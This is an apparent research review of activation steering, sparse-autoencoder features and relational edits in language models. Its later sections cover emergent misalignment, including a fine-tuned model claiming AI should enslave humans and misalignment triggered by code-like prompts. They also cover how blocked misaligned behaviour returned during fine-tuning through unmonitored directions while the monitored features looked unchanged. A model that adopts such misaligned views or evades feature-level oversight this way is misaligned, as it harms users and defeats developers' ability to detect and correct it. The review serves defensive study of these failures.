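Ordinary steering moves the activation along a straight line. Suppose two concepts lie on a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. The midpoint of the arc is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. If the model's activations for these concepts stay near the circle, the straight line passes through activations the model rarely produces, while the arc avoids them.

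For two concepts separated by an angle θ on a ring of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(θ/2) from the centre. This distance is 0.97 for neighbouring months on an evenly spaced ring, so a straight push barely leaves the ring. It falls to 0.22 for weekdays three days apart and to 0 for opposite months, where the midpoint is equally far from every month.

*PersonaManifold* (2026) divides the length of the curved path by that of the straight one to predict when the choice between them matters. On a circle, this ratio is 1.11 for points 90 degrees apart and 1.57 for opposite points. The paper applies the idea to personas, the characters a language model can adopt. For pairs of personas with a high ratio, the straight path crossed regions where the researchers had observed no personas, and the model behaved incoherently there. The two paths nearly coincided for pairs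 with a low ratio.

### Fitting a curve to weekdays, months, letters and ages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and people's ages. They took the activations at layer 28, kept the 64 dimensions with the most variation, and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve through these averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages.

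They fitted a second curve to the model's answers. Each answer is a list of probabilities, one for each day plus one for all other words. They averaged these lists in the same way and took the square root of every entry. The distance between two answers p and q is then the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

Distances along the activation curve correlated strongly with distances along the answer curve, at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other three tasks. Straight-line distances between activations predicted the answers less well, with correlations from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays.

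For the steering test, the researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on a path between two averages, h₀ and h₁. As t goes from 0 to 1, the paths are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two concepts along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation.

On the curved path, probability moved from each day to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day. The researchers call these jumps "teleportation".

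The real curve probably bends through more than two dimensions, because a flat circle can't fully explain the jumps. On a flat circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is short but still points between Tuesday and Wednesday. In the extreme case where every day had its own perpendicular direction of length 1, the midpoint would have an inner product of 0.5 with Monday and Thursday and 0 with the days between them, so a straight push would skip those days.

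### How large the difference is

Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its answers were from the model's natural ones, so a lower score means more natural answers. At each point on the path, they measured the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), from the answer p to the closest answer q on the answer curve, then summed these distances.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tried their own path, using a small network they trained to arrange activations so that distances match differences between the model's answers. The two studies' scores appear to be on different scales, so scores in the table can be compared only within each study.

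| Task | Original: straight | Original: curved | Repeat: straight | Repeat: curved | Repeat: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

In the original study, the curved path scored 2.8 times lower than the straight path on average. In the repeat, it made almost no difference for weekdays and did slightly worse for months and ages.

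Oozeer and colleagues blame the restriction to 64 dimensions. The other 4,032 dimensions keep their values from the original prompt, so the model may not respond to the change. Even at the end of the path, the target day was the top answer for only 29% of weekday pairs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because for months and ages the target was always the top answer at the end, and the curved path still had no advantage. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted their curves in 64 dimensions. The benefit of following the curve therefore seems to depend on details that neither study isolates.

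The learned path gave much more natural answers for weekdays and months but less natural ones for letters and ages. It put more probability on the target in all four tasks (0.785 against 0.138 for ages), but the comparison is uneven because it replaced the whole activation. For ages, it passed through only 14% of the ages in between, while the fitted curve passed through 95%, so a method can evidently reach the target well without following a natural route.

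Whether the path is straight or curved matters less if the editor can place the activation exactly on the target, because both paths end there. It matters when a push stops partway or overshoots, which is likely in ordinary steering because it adds a vector of one fixed strength to many different activations.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the activations they found followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the R² was 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for straight lines. Because the search started from the answers, these results are better evidence than the matching distances that the model's answers depend on the curve.

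Two further experiments extended the method from one-dimensional curves to a surface and from text to video. In the first, the prompt assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, and steering along the fitted surface changed the horizontal position with little effect on the vertical one. In the second, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly up the hill.

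In the language tasks, the steered concept was always the model's next word. The researchers leave effects on longer answers, and less visible concepts such as refusal, for future work.

### A change in the mean that also changes the spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) offer independent evidence of a side effect, from an experiment where they could measure the intended and unintended changes separately. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. Activations for lists with the same spread but different means lay along a curve.

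The researchers then tried to raise the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. They first moved the activation in a straight line toward the average activation for a mean of 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the standard deviation was far too large. When they moved the activation along the curve instead, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

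Directions taken from classifiers that detect each mean gave a similar result. Pushing along the difference between the classifiers for 300 and 700 also distorted the predictions. Following a path through the directions for the means in between kept the spread steady, but only from 300 to about 500.

The model's predictions also widened without any edit when the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight push may therefore have produced a state that the model also reaches when it is uncertain. The wider spread would still be a side effect, because the editor meant to change only the mean.

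### Following a curve with SAE features

Manifold steering with an SAE changes feature strengths together and leaves the dictionary as it is, so an editor could follow a curve without changing any angle between features. In the 90-degree example, if one feature points along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), setting both strengths to 0.71 gives the midpoint of the arc, while setting both to 0.5 gives the midpoint of the straight line.

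Steering along a curve is harder in practice because SAEs spread one curve over many features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The features typically covered short, overlapping stretches of a curve. When the curve represented years, some features fired on a particular last digit and others carried information about the decade. Turning up one such feature pushes the activation off the curve, and the researchers suggest this is one reason steering with single features is often unreliable.

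Cosine similarity is a poor way to find features that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature and tried to recover the three groups. They succeeded using statistics on which features fire together, but not using decoder cosines. The test covered only nine features, but the result fits the geometry, since features for distant parts of a ring can point in very different directions. An editor who used cosines to decide which features to protect could miss part of the ring. Cosine similarity is also a weak predictor of side effects in ordinary steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the effects that steering one behaviour had on others.

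### Rearranging several tokens at once

Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, comes closer to a relational edit by changing the activations of many tokens together. Kobrosly calls the set of activation vectors for the tokens in a relation, taken in a fixed order, a relation frame. The vector of token i can be written as

cᵢ = m + sᵢ

where m is the centroid, or average, of all the vectors, and sᵢ is what remains. The remainders together form the frame's shape. The distance between two tokens is ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖, so moving the centroid changes no distance, while changing the shape generally does.

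Kobrosly first looked for signs of these frames with a measure called Plücker sign entropy. For a group of k tokens, it uses k coordinates per token, computed from the main axes of variation in the prompt's activations. These form a k × k table, and the sign of its determinant gives the group's orientation. For two vectors in a plane, the sign shows whether the shorter turn from one to the other is clockwise or anticlockwise. If a share p of the groups has a positive sign, the entropy is

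H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when all the signs agree, 1 when they split evenly, and 0.47 when they split 90 to 10.

In Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, groups of tokens from the same relation had more consistent signs than scrambled groups. For relations among three to six things, the entropy was 0.11 to 0.95 lower. Kobrosly chose the layers after seeing the results, but the difference remained when half of the prompts were used to choose the layer and the other half for the test. Tokens in the same relation may also be arranged more regularly in the text than scrambled ones, which could explain part of the effect.

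### The steering test on a grid

The steering test used prompts that describe an 8 × 8 grid, with YES or NO marking whether each row is linked to each column. In the clean version, every row links to its own column. In the altered version, several rows link to the same column, so the correct answer is different. Kobrosly ran the altered prompt, changed the vectors of selected YES and NO tokens at layer 5, and measured

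recovery = (g_edited − g_altered) / (g_clean − g_altered)

where g is the model's raw score for the clean answer minus its score for the altered one. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model favoured the clean answer as strongly as it did on the clean prompt.

| Change to the YES and NO vectors | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean centroid and clean shape | 1.006 | 0.996 |
| Clean shape only | 1.006 | 0.995 |
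| Clean centroid only | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Random noise of the same size | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Random rotation | 0.478 | 0.603 |
| Clean shape, vectors shuffled among tokens | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| Mirror image of the clean shape | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Clean shape from another prompt | 1.009 | 0.992 |
| Altered shape from another prompt | 0.024 | −0.001 |
| Clean change applied to other tokens | −0.096 | −0.040 |

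Changing the shape alone switched the answer, and neither the choice of tokens nor the size of the change can explain this. The random rotations are a less successful control, because they produced about half the full effect.

The mirror image is the most informative result for relational edits. It had almost no effect on the answer, even though a reflection preserves every distance and angle within the shape. Restoring the right distances was therefore not enough, because the vectors also had to point in directions that later layers could use.

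Writing in the clean shape may work for a simpler reason. At layer 5, a marker's vector probably still represents mostly whether the word is YES or NO, so writing in the clean shape may amount to rewriting the grid. If moving a link turns one YES into NO and one NO into YES, the average hardly changes, so the centroid-only control would do almost nothing by construction. Kobrosly also corrected the markers a few at a time and reached the same final recovery. Writing a generic YES or NO vector at each marker would show whether the detailed shape matters.

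The test could not work in the 8B model, which answered only 25% of the clean prompts correctly. In the larger models, the test covered 32 prompts and one editing layer, with the weights stored at reduced precision. The clean grid always had the same links, so success with a shape from another prompt doesn't show that one relation can replace a different one. The edits barely raised the probability of the other answer options, but Kobrosly did not test their effect on unrelated text or tasks.

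### A prompt that overrides the stored order

A prompt can rearrange a model's concepts without directly editing its activations. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the normal calendar no longer applied and that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one. They then asked questions about each day and averaged the activations at the last token before the answer.

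To see which order the activations followed, they subtracted the overall average and computed 1 minus the cosine similarity for every pair of days. They compared these values with the number of steps between the days on a ring:

Tᵢⱼ = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

where i and j are positions in the order and N is 7. Monday and Wednesday are two steps apart in the usual week but only one if the prompt puts them next to each other. The table gives the rank correlation of the activations with each order.

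| Model | Order in the prompt | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 |

In the two largest models, the declared order almost completely replaced the usual one. The 9B Qwen model kept the usual order for days but followed the declared order for months (0.60 against 0.19). Llama 3.1 8B formed no usable map of the new order.

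The prompt could also change the type of arrangement. When it described the days as a family tree, the two largest models grouped them by level in the tree, and the ring disappeared. Both models also built rings and trees from ordinary nouns with no usual order, such as "apple" and "river".

David and Fomin tested whether the models use the new order by replacing the vector for the day in the question with the vector for another day from the same prompt. Under the scrambled order, Gemma 4 31B then always named the day that follows the substitute in that order. Under the usual order, the same swap always produced the day that normally follows the substitute. A random vector of the same size produced these answers only at chance level.

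This shows that the model reads the day's identity from the vector and applies the order in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model computes the answer from distances on the ring, and David and Fomin don't claim that it does. Some of their results suggest that it doesn't. On questions of one to six steps, the two large models, Gemma and Qwen, were right 57% and 44% of the time when they had to make the whole move at once without writing out their reasoning, compared with 100% and 99% when they worked through one step at a time. A model that could calculate freely with positions on the ring should have less trouble with longer jumps.

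The activations still followed the normal order of the week at the token for the day itself, and the declared order appeared only toward the end of the question.

### Whether an edit would hold in another context

None of these experiments edited a relation and then contradicted it in the prompt, so we can only infer how a prompt would affect an edited relation. If a prompt can override an order that a model learned from its whole training set, it can probably override one that an editor added later. For example, an edit that swaps June and July might work when the prompt says nothing about the calendar and fail when the prompt lists the months in their normal order. An editor could check this by asking the model the same questions with no stated order, with the normal order, and with an order that matches neither the edit nor the calendar.

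Where the edit is made probably matters too. Rearranging the days at their own tokens might have little effect if the model gets the order from elsewhere in the prompt. An editor who measured distances only at those tokens could wrongly conclude that the edit had worked, even though the model's answers followed a different order. Measuring at the last token as well would reveal the mismatch.

After an edit to SAE decoder directions separates two concepts, a new prompt could bring them close together again even if every edited cosine stayed fixed, because the prompt affects which features fire and how strongly. Tests on a small model may also overstate how durable an edit would be in a large one, since the 9B Qwen model kept the usual order of the days under a prompt that overrode it in the 27B model.

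## Holding features in place during fine-tuning, and how the blocked behaviour returned

A permanent edit has to survive further training as well as new prompts. The closest evidence comes from *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), which tested whether a feature-level change lasts as training continues. It used a penalty to constrain the strength of 20 SAE features while fine-tuning a language model, but did not edit relations such as the distances between features. The change held for one pass through the data. With more passes, the blocked behaviour returned, although the penalty on the 20 features stayed close to zero.

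The blocked behaviour was emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated situations. After Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0%. For instance, it claimed that AI should enslave humans.

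### Finding features that control the behaviour

Blocking works only if the chosen features help cause the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu adapted their selection method from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million SAE features in GPT-4o and identified the 10 that most strongly controlled its misalignment, including one that represents a "toxic persona". A few features can have a large effect in other models too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in four open-weight models by steering with single features (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering the other way brought misaligned models back to nearly normal rates.

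Ustaomeroglu and Qu first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of deliberately incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They compared this model with the original using an SAE of about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. Both models processed 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour. For each feature k, the researchers calculated the activation shift

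Δₖ = (mean strength in the misaligned model) − (mean strength in the original model)

They kept the 250 features with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.

A feature can shift a lot as a by-product of training without causing misalignment, so the researchers ran a causal test called induce-and-repair steering. They pushed the original model along a feature's decoder direction, with the same sign as the shift, and measured how much misalignment rose. Then they pushed the misaligned model the opposite way and measured how much it fell. The feature's score is the sum of the two effects. For example, a feature that raised misalignment from 0% to 15% in the original model and lowered it from 40% to 31% in the misaligned one would score 24 points.

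Strong steering can also turn a model's answers into nonsense, which would look like a successful repair. The researchers therefore tried a range of steering strengths on the features that did best and used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They dropped features that failed either half of the test at that strength, ranked the others by their repair effect, and kept the top 20.

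### A penalty that acts in one direction

The researchers then fine-tuned the original model again, using a frozen copy of it as a reference. The new loss was

L = L_task + λ [ Σ₊ ReLU(fₖ − fₖ⁰)² + Σ₋ ReLU(fₖ⁰ − fₖ)² ]

Here L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, fₖ is the strength of feature k in the model during training, and fₖ⁰ is its strength in the frozen copy on the same text. The first sum covers the chosen features that had grown stronger in the misaligned model, and the second covers those that had grown weaker. The penalty is an average over the tokens in the training answers.

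If one feature in the first group rose by 0.04 at every token, the bracket would equal 0.0016. With λ at 1,000, that would add 1.6 to the loss. If the feature fell by 0.04 instead, the penalty would be zero. Training can change the 20 features without penalty as long as it moves them away from misalignment.

The SAE stays frozen, so its decoder directions and the cosines between them do not change. Fine-tuning updates only the model's weights, through low-rank corrections.

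### Results after one pass

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 prompts they had not used to choose the features. Two other language models graded each answer for misalignment from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The graders separately marked answers as incoherent, off-topic or absurd, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu counted all three as incoherent.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. At λ = 1,000 the rate fell to 21% with little incoherence. At λ = 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Incoherence can't account for most of the improvement, because even if every incoherent answer would otherwise have been misaligned, the total would be only 14.8%.

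The model also kept giving bad financial advice, as it was trained to do. The test is demanding because the method has to preserve this behaviour while keeping harmful answers from spreading to other subjects.

Some of the incoherence came from the layers after the SAE. A penalty at layer 20 sends no training signal to layers 21 to 32, so those layers learn only from the financial task. When the researchers froze them, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its starting level, even under strong penalties. A relational edit at one layer could also leave later layers free to change, and freezing them might limit the damage.

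The same 20 features also worked outside finance. The researchers reused them while fine-tuning on six tasks, including bad health advice and insecure code. At λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% relative to training without it. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points. Performance on the intended task fell by 4.14% in relative terms, so a model that would have given the intended bad advice 80% of the time would give it about 77% of the time.

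A larger set of 42 features seemed to do even better, and also improved performance on the intended task. However, the paper gives conflicting figures for this set at the same penalty strength, so the 20-feature results are a safer guide. In one place it reports that misalignment falls by 97% and task performance rises by 40%, and in another it reports 95% and 25%.

### Controls

Several variations show that the choice of features and the direction of the penalty both matter.

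| What the penalty covered | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|
| 20 features chosen at random | No reduction |
| 20 features with the largest shifts, without the steering tests | Partial reduction |
| The chosen 20, with the penalized directions shuffled | Much weaker than the full method |
| Only the chosen features that had risen, or only those that had fallen | Weaker than the full method |
| Features chosen at the last layer instead of layer 20 | Much weaker than the full method |

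The random features are the most useful control because they rule out the possibility that penalizing any 20 features would have worked. The last-layer result is less clear, since the SAE for that layer came from a different version of the model.

Misalignment dropped sharply when the number of penalized features rose from 10 to 13, but penalizing only the three added features had little effect. The behaviour evidently depends on a group of features acting together, so an editor who finds one strong feature can't assume it controls the whole behaviour.

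### Comparison with other methods

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty with four alternatives:

- KL regularization penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model has less need to adopt that behaviour by default.
- Preventive steering adds a harmful direction to the activations during training, for a similar reason.
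- Test-time steering pushes against the harmful behaviour after training has finished.

BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of them at a similar level of performance on the intended task. But that task was to give bad advice, which puts some of the alternatives at a disadvantage. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that inoculation prompting and preventive steering also make it harder for a model to learn narrow harmful behaviour. This would not count against them on a harmless task, so the ranking could change.

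The comparison also leaves out the method that did best in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, which did not include BLOCK-EM. That method mixes ordinary training examples into the fine-tuning data without constraining any features. It selects examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does.

Standard test questions can also miss misalignment that depends on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

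A similar problem affects repairs made after training. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment on their tests by fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful examples after training on insecure code, but prompts that resembled code still brought out misaligned answers. They did not test BLOCK-EM. A suitable test of it would put unrelated questions in a financial setting, such as asking a model trained on financial advice how to settle a family argument during dinner with the family's accountant.

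### Misalignment returns

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then continued the fine-tuning for more epochs (passes through the data) with the penalty still in place. Misalignment gradually returned even when the penalty was strong. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, compared with 21% in the one-epoch experiments with a penalty a third as strong. The two figures are not exactly comparable because the longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule.

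The "prolonged" training lasted only about 184 weight updates, or two epochs on 5,900 examples in batches of 64.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so fine-tuning had not simply improved financial performance by letting the penalty grow. An editor monitoring only the constrained features would have seen no sign that the behaviour was returning.

However, the penalty covers only the financial answers used in training, and the misalignment appeared on other prompts. The strengths of the 20 features could have stayed low on financial text and risen elsewhere. Measuring them on the test prompts would show whether this happened.

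Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The meaning of the SAE's features may have drifted during training, so that the penalty no longer acted on the original mechanism.
- The model may have used other directions at layer 20 that the 20 features did not cover.
- The layers after layer 20 may have learned to produce the behaviour without any misaligned signal from layer 20.

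### Testing for drift in the features

To check for drift, the researchers measured how well the frozen SAE reconstructed the activations at layer 20 during training. The mean squared error and cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions stayed stable. The researchers also cite earlier work in which SAEs transferred well between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

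Good reconstruction is weak evidence against drift. It shows that the dictionary as a whole still fits the activations, but twenty features out of 131,000 could have changed their roles without much effect on the total error. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also treat the measurement as a light check.

A more direct test would be to repeat the repair steering with the original 20 features on the model in which misalignment had returned. If steering with those features no longer reduced misalignment, either their role had changed or the model no longer relied on them. Examining the texts that activate each feature most strongly would help distinguish these possibilities.

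### Testing the later layers

The researchers tested the bypass explanation by repeating the long runs with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers are not necessary for its return, though they might contribute when the layers are not frozen.

The second test was activation patching, which replaces some of one model's activations with another's during a run. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the original model and the model whose misalignment had returned on the same text. Each time the misaligned model produced a token, they replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals.

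Layers 21 to 32 kept their altered weights during this test, so those weights could not produce the misalignment on their own. The signal must have been present at layer 20 or earlier. But the patch replaced the whole activation vector, so it doesn't show which directions carried the signal. Drifted features would give this result, and so would directions that the 20 features don't cover. Patching only the part of the activation that the 20 features represent, and then only the rest, would help distinguish these explanations.

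In another version of the test, the researchers patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that the early layers are responsible. But an early patch also changes the input to more layers, so it might have a larger effect wherever the cause lies.

### Other directions in the same layer

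The remaining explanation is that the model learned to use other directions at layer 20, which the geometry makes easy. Each activation vector there has 4,096 dimensions, and the SAE measures each feature along one encoder direction. The activation can therefore move in at least 4,076 dimensions without changing any of the 20 measurements.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can restore a blocked behaviour. Suppose later layers respond to misalignment along (0.8, 0.6), and the penalty prevents any increase in the first coordinate. Without the penalty, training could raise the later layers' reading by 1 with a step of length 1 along (0.8, 0.6). With the penalty, training could still raise it by 1, but would need a step of length 1.67 along (0, 1), which the penalty doesn't affect. The larger step would be consistent with the behaviour taking longer to return.

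To look for such routes, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the feature search, comparing the model in which misalignment had returned with the original. They found a new set of 20 features at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment. Its average score was 14 points, against 24 for the first set. The gap may be partly because the second model was less misaligned, which left less to repair.

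The search also makes it less likely that the original features had risen again outside finance. It measured shifts on the same 44 general prompts as before, so it would probably have selected those features again if they had caused the behaviour to return.

The researchers then repeated the long training runs with an expanded set of 100 features from both searches. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 at every stage and penalty strength they compared. This supports the idea that the original set had left usable directions unblocked.

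But the expanded set was also five times as large. In the researchers' other experiments, misalignment depended far more on the number of features than on which search they came from, so 100 features from the first search alone might have worked as well. That result would still be consistent with incomplete coverage, but it would mean the second search had not found the particular routes the model used.

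Ustaomeroglu and Qu favour this explanation because the other two fit the tests less well. The dictionary still reconstructs the activations, misalignment returns without any change to the later layers, and restoring the original activations at layer 20 removes the misalignment. The evidence against the later layers as the cause is strong, but the case against drift rests mostly on the reconstruction check, so some drift could have occurred alongside the rerouting.

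Covering more directions generally lowered performance on the intended task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilize training. Even a set of 100 features leaves at least 3,996 dimensions free. By contrast, one method that Kaczér and colleagues tested penalizes the squared distance between the model's whole activation vector and the original one at several layers. This blocks far more of the ways the behaviour could return, but it also penalizes changes that the new task needs.

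### Stopping before the behaviour returns

A simpler response is to stop training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually master the target task before they become misaligned, and that early stopping avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. But Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would be enough, because in their experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, skill at the insecure-code task was still improving after misalignment had begun to appear.

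The two findings may differ because the models and tasks were different. For BLOCK-EM, stopping after one epoch kept most of the benefit, but the right stopping point could vary between datasets, so checking behaviour during training would be safer than fixing the number of epochs in advance.

Differences in response length can also distort those checks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few harmless examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, largely because of a difference in response length. When the researchers matched the lengths without changing the meaning, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. A similar artifact could affect how quickly misalignment seems to return in longer BLOCK-EM runs. It is less likely to explain the result of the comparison with random features, because that comparison used the same training data.

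### Implications for a relational edit

If the training objective still rewards the old behaviour, fine-tuning can restore it through directions that the edit did not cover. Nobody has shown this for edits to the angles between SAE features, but it could happen there too.

Suppose an editor makes the decoder directions of two features, d₁ and d₂, perpendicular, and later training rewards the model for treating the two concepts alike. The model could activate a third feature, with direction d₃, for both concepts. If all three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and every active feature has strength 1, the representations of the two concepts are d₁ + d₃ and d₂ + d₃. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, although every angle in the dictionary is unchanged. A later layer that reads d₃ would respond to both concepts.

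The distance between the two representations would not reveal the problem either, because the shared part cancels and the distance is √2 with or without the third feature. An editor would need to check both the model's behaviour and the cosine between the full representations.

Fixing more distances would block some of the ways the behaviour could return, but not all of them, because training could still shift or rotate a whole set of concepts without changing the distances between them.

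A relational edit would probably fail sooner if later training opposed it more strongly. BLOCK-EM faced unusually strong opposition because the training data rewarded bad advice while the penalty had to stop the same tendency from spreading. An edit that separates two concepts might last much longer if the new data rarely involve either one.

The BLOCK-EM penalty remained active throughout training. A one-time edit to the weights would not have this protection, and neither would the self–other overlap described earlier once its loss was switched off. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that KL regularization is similarly fragile, because misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty.

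Researchers could measure how well a relational edit lasts by training separate copies of the edited model on three kinds of data: text that rewards the old relation, text that supports the new one, and text unrelated to both. They would need to track the edited angles, the strengths of other features and the model's answers. If the old answers returned only in the copy trained on text that rewards the old relation, while its edited angles stayed fixed, that would be good evidence of rerouting.

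## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a feature dictionary

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for routine reasons, such as teaching it a new task. No one has fine-tuned a model after a relational edit and then remeasured the angles between its features, but researchers have applied the same SAE to a model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the SAE's decoder directions, so the cosines between those directions stay the same. These experiments can show which features fire and how well the old dictionary still fits, but not whether the angles between features have changed.

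### SAE activations before and after fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model that Google had already trained to follow instructions, each on a different task. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), responding to harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. Tool calling had 50 training examples, and the other tasks had 2,000 each.

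Chopra then ran the same held-out text through the original and tuned models and measured the cosine similarity between their activation vectors at each token, and between their SAE feature strengths. The SAEs had about 16,000, 65,000 or 262,000 features and covered layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26. The table gives both scores at the end of training for the largest SAEs.

| Task | Activations: layer 7 | Activations: layer 13 | Activations: layer 22 | SAE: layer 7 | SAE: layer 13 | SAE: layer 22 |
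|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.960 with the originals, while the SAE score fell as low as 0.557. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 0.509, for MultiNLI at layer 22, but doesn't state the dictionary size. Chopra concludes that meaning changed substantially even though the activations stayed stable. But the two scores can differ this much when very little has changed.

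### How a slight shift can switch many features

The SAEs in this study set a feature's strength to zero unless its reading exceeds a threshold. Suppose 21 features point in perpendicular directions, each with a threshold of 0.30. One has a reading of 1. Ten others have readings of 0.31 and fire, and the remaining ten have readings of 0.29 and don't. Fine-tuning then lowers the first ten to 0.29 and raises the second ten to 0.31.

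The new activation vector is almost the same as the old one. Their cosine similarity is

(1 + 20 × 0.31 × 0.29) / (1 + 10 × 0.31² + 10 × 0.29²) ≈ 0.999

But ten features have switched off and ten others have switched on, so only the strong feature is active both times. The cosine similarity between the two lists of feature strengths is

1 / (1 + 10 × 0.31²) ≈ 0.51

No concept's direction moved, and no reading changed by more than 7%.

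Real SAEs do switch features this easily. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off one feature at a time in small language models and recorded the effect on the next layer's SAE. In five pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed which features were active in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that turned on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths. In an SAE with a plain ReLU, such features accounted for only 5%, because their strengths grow gradually from zero instead of jumping.

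Li also found that the features entering and leaving the set make the change in activations look larger than it is. Chopra's SAEs have a similar jump at the threshold, so their scores probably exaggerate the change too, although Li did not test that design.

The score for raw activations, by contrast, can understate a change. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. A direction common to all tokens can hide an even larger change. If an activation has a component of 10 along that direction and a component of 1 along the direction for a particular concept, replacing the concept with an unrelated one leaves a cosine of 0.99 between the old and new activations.

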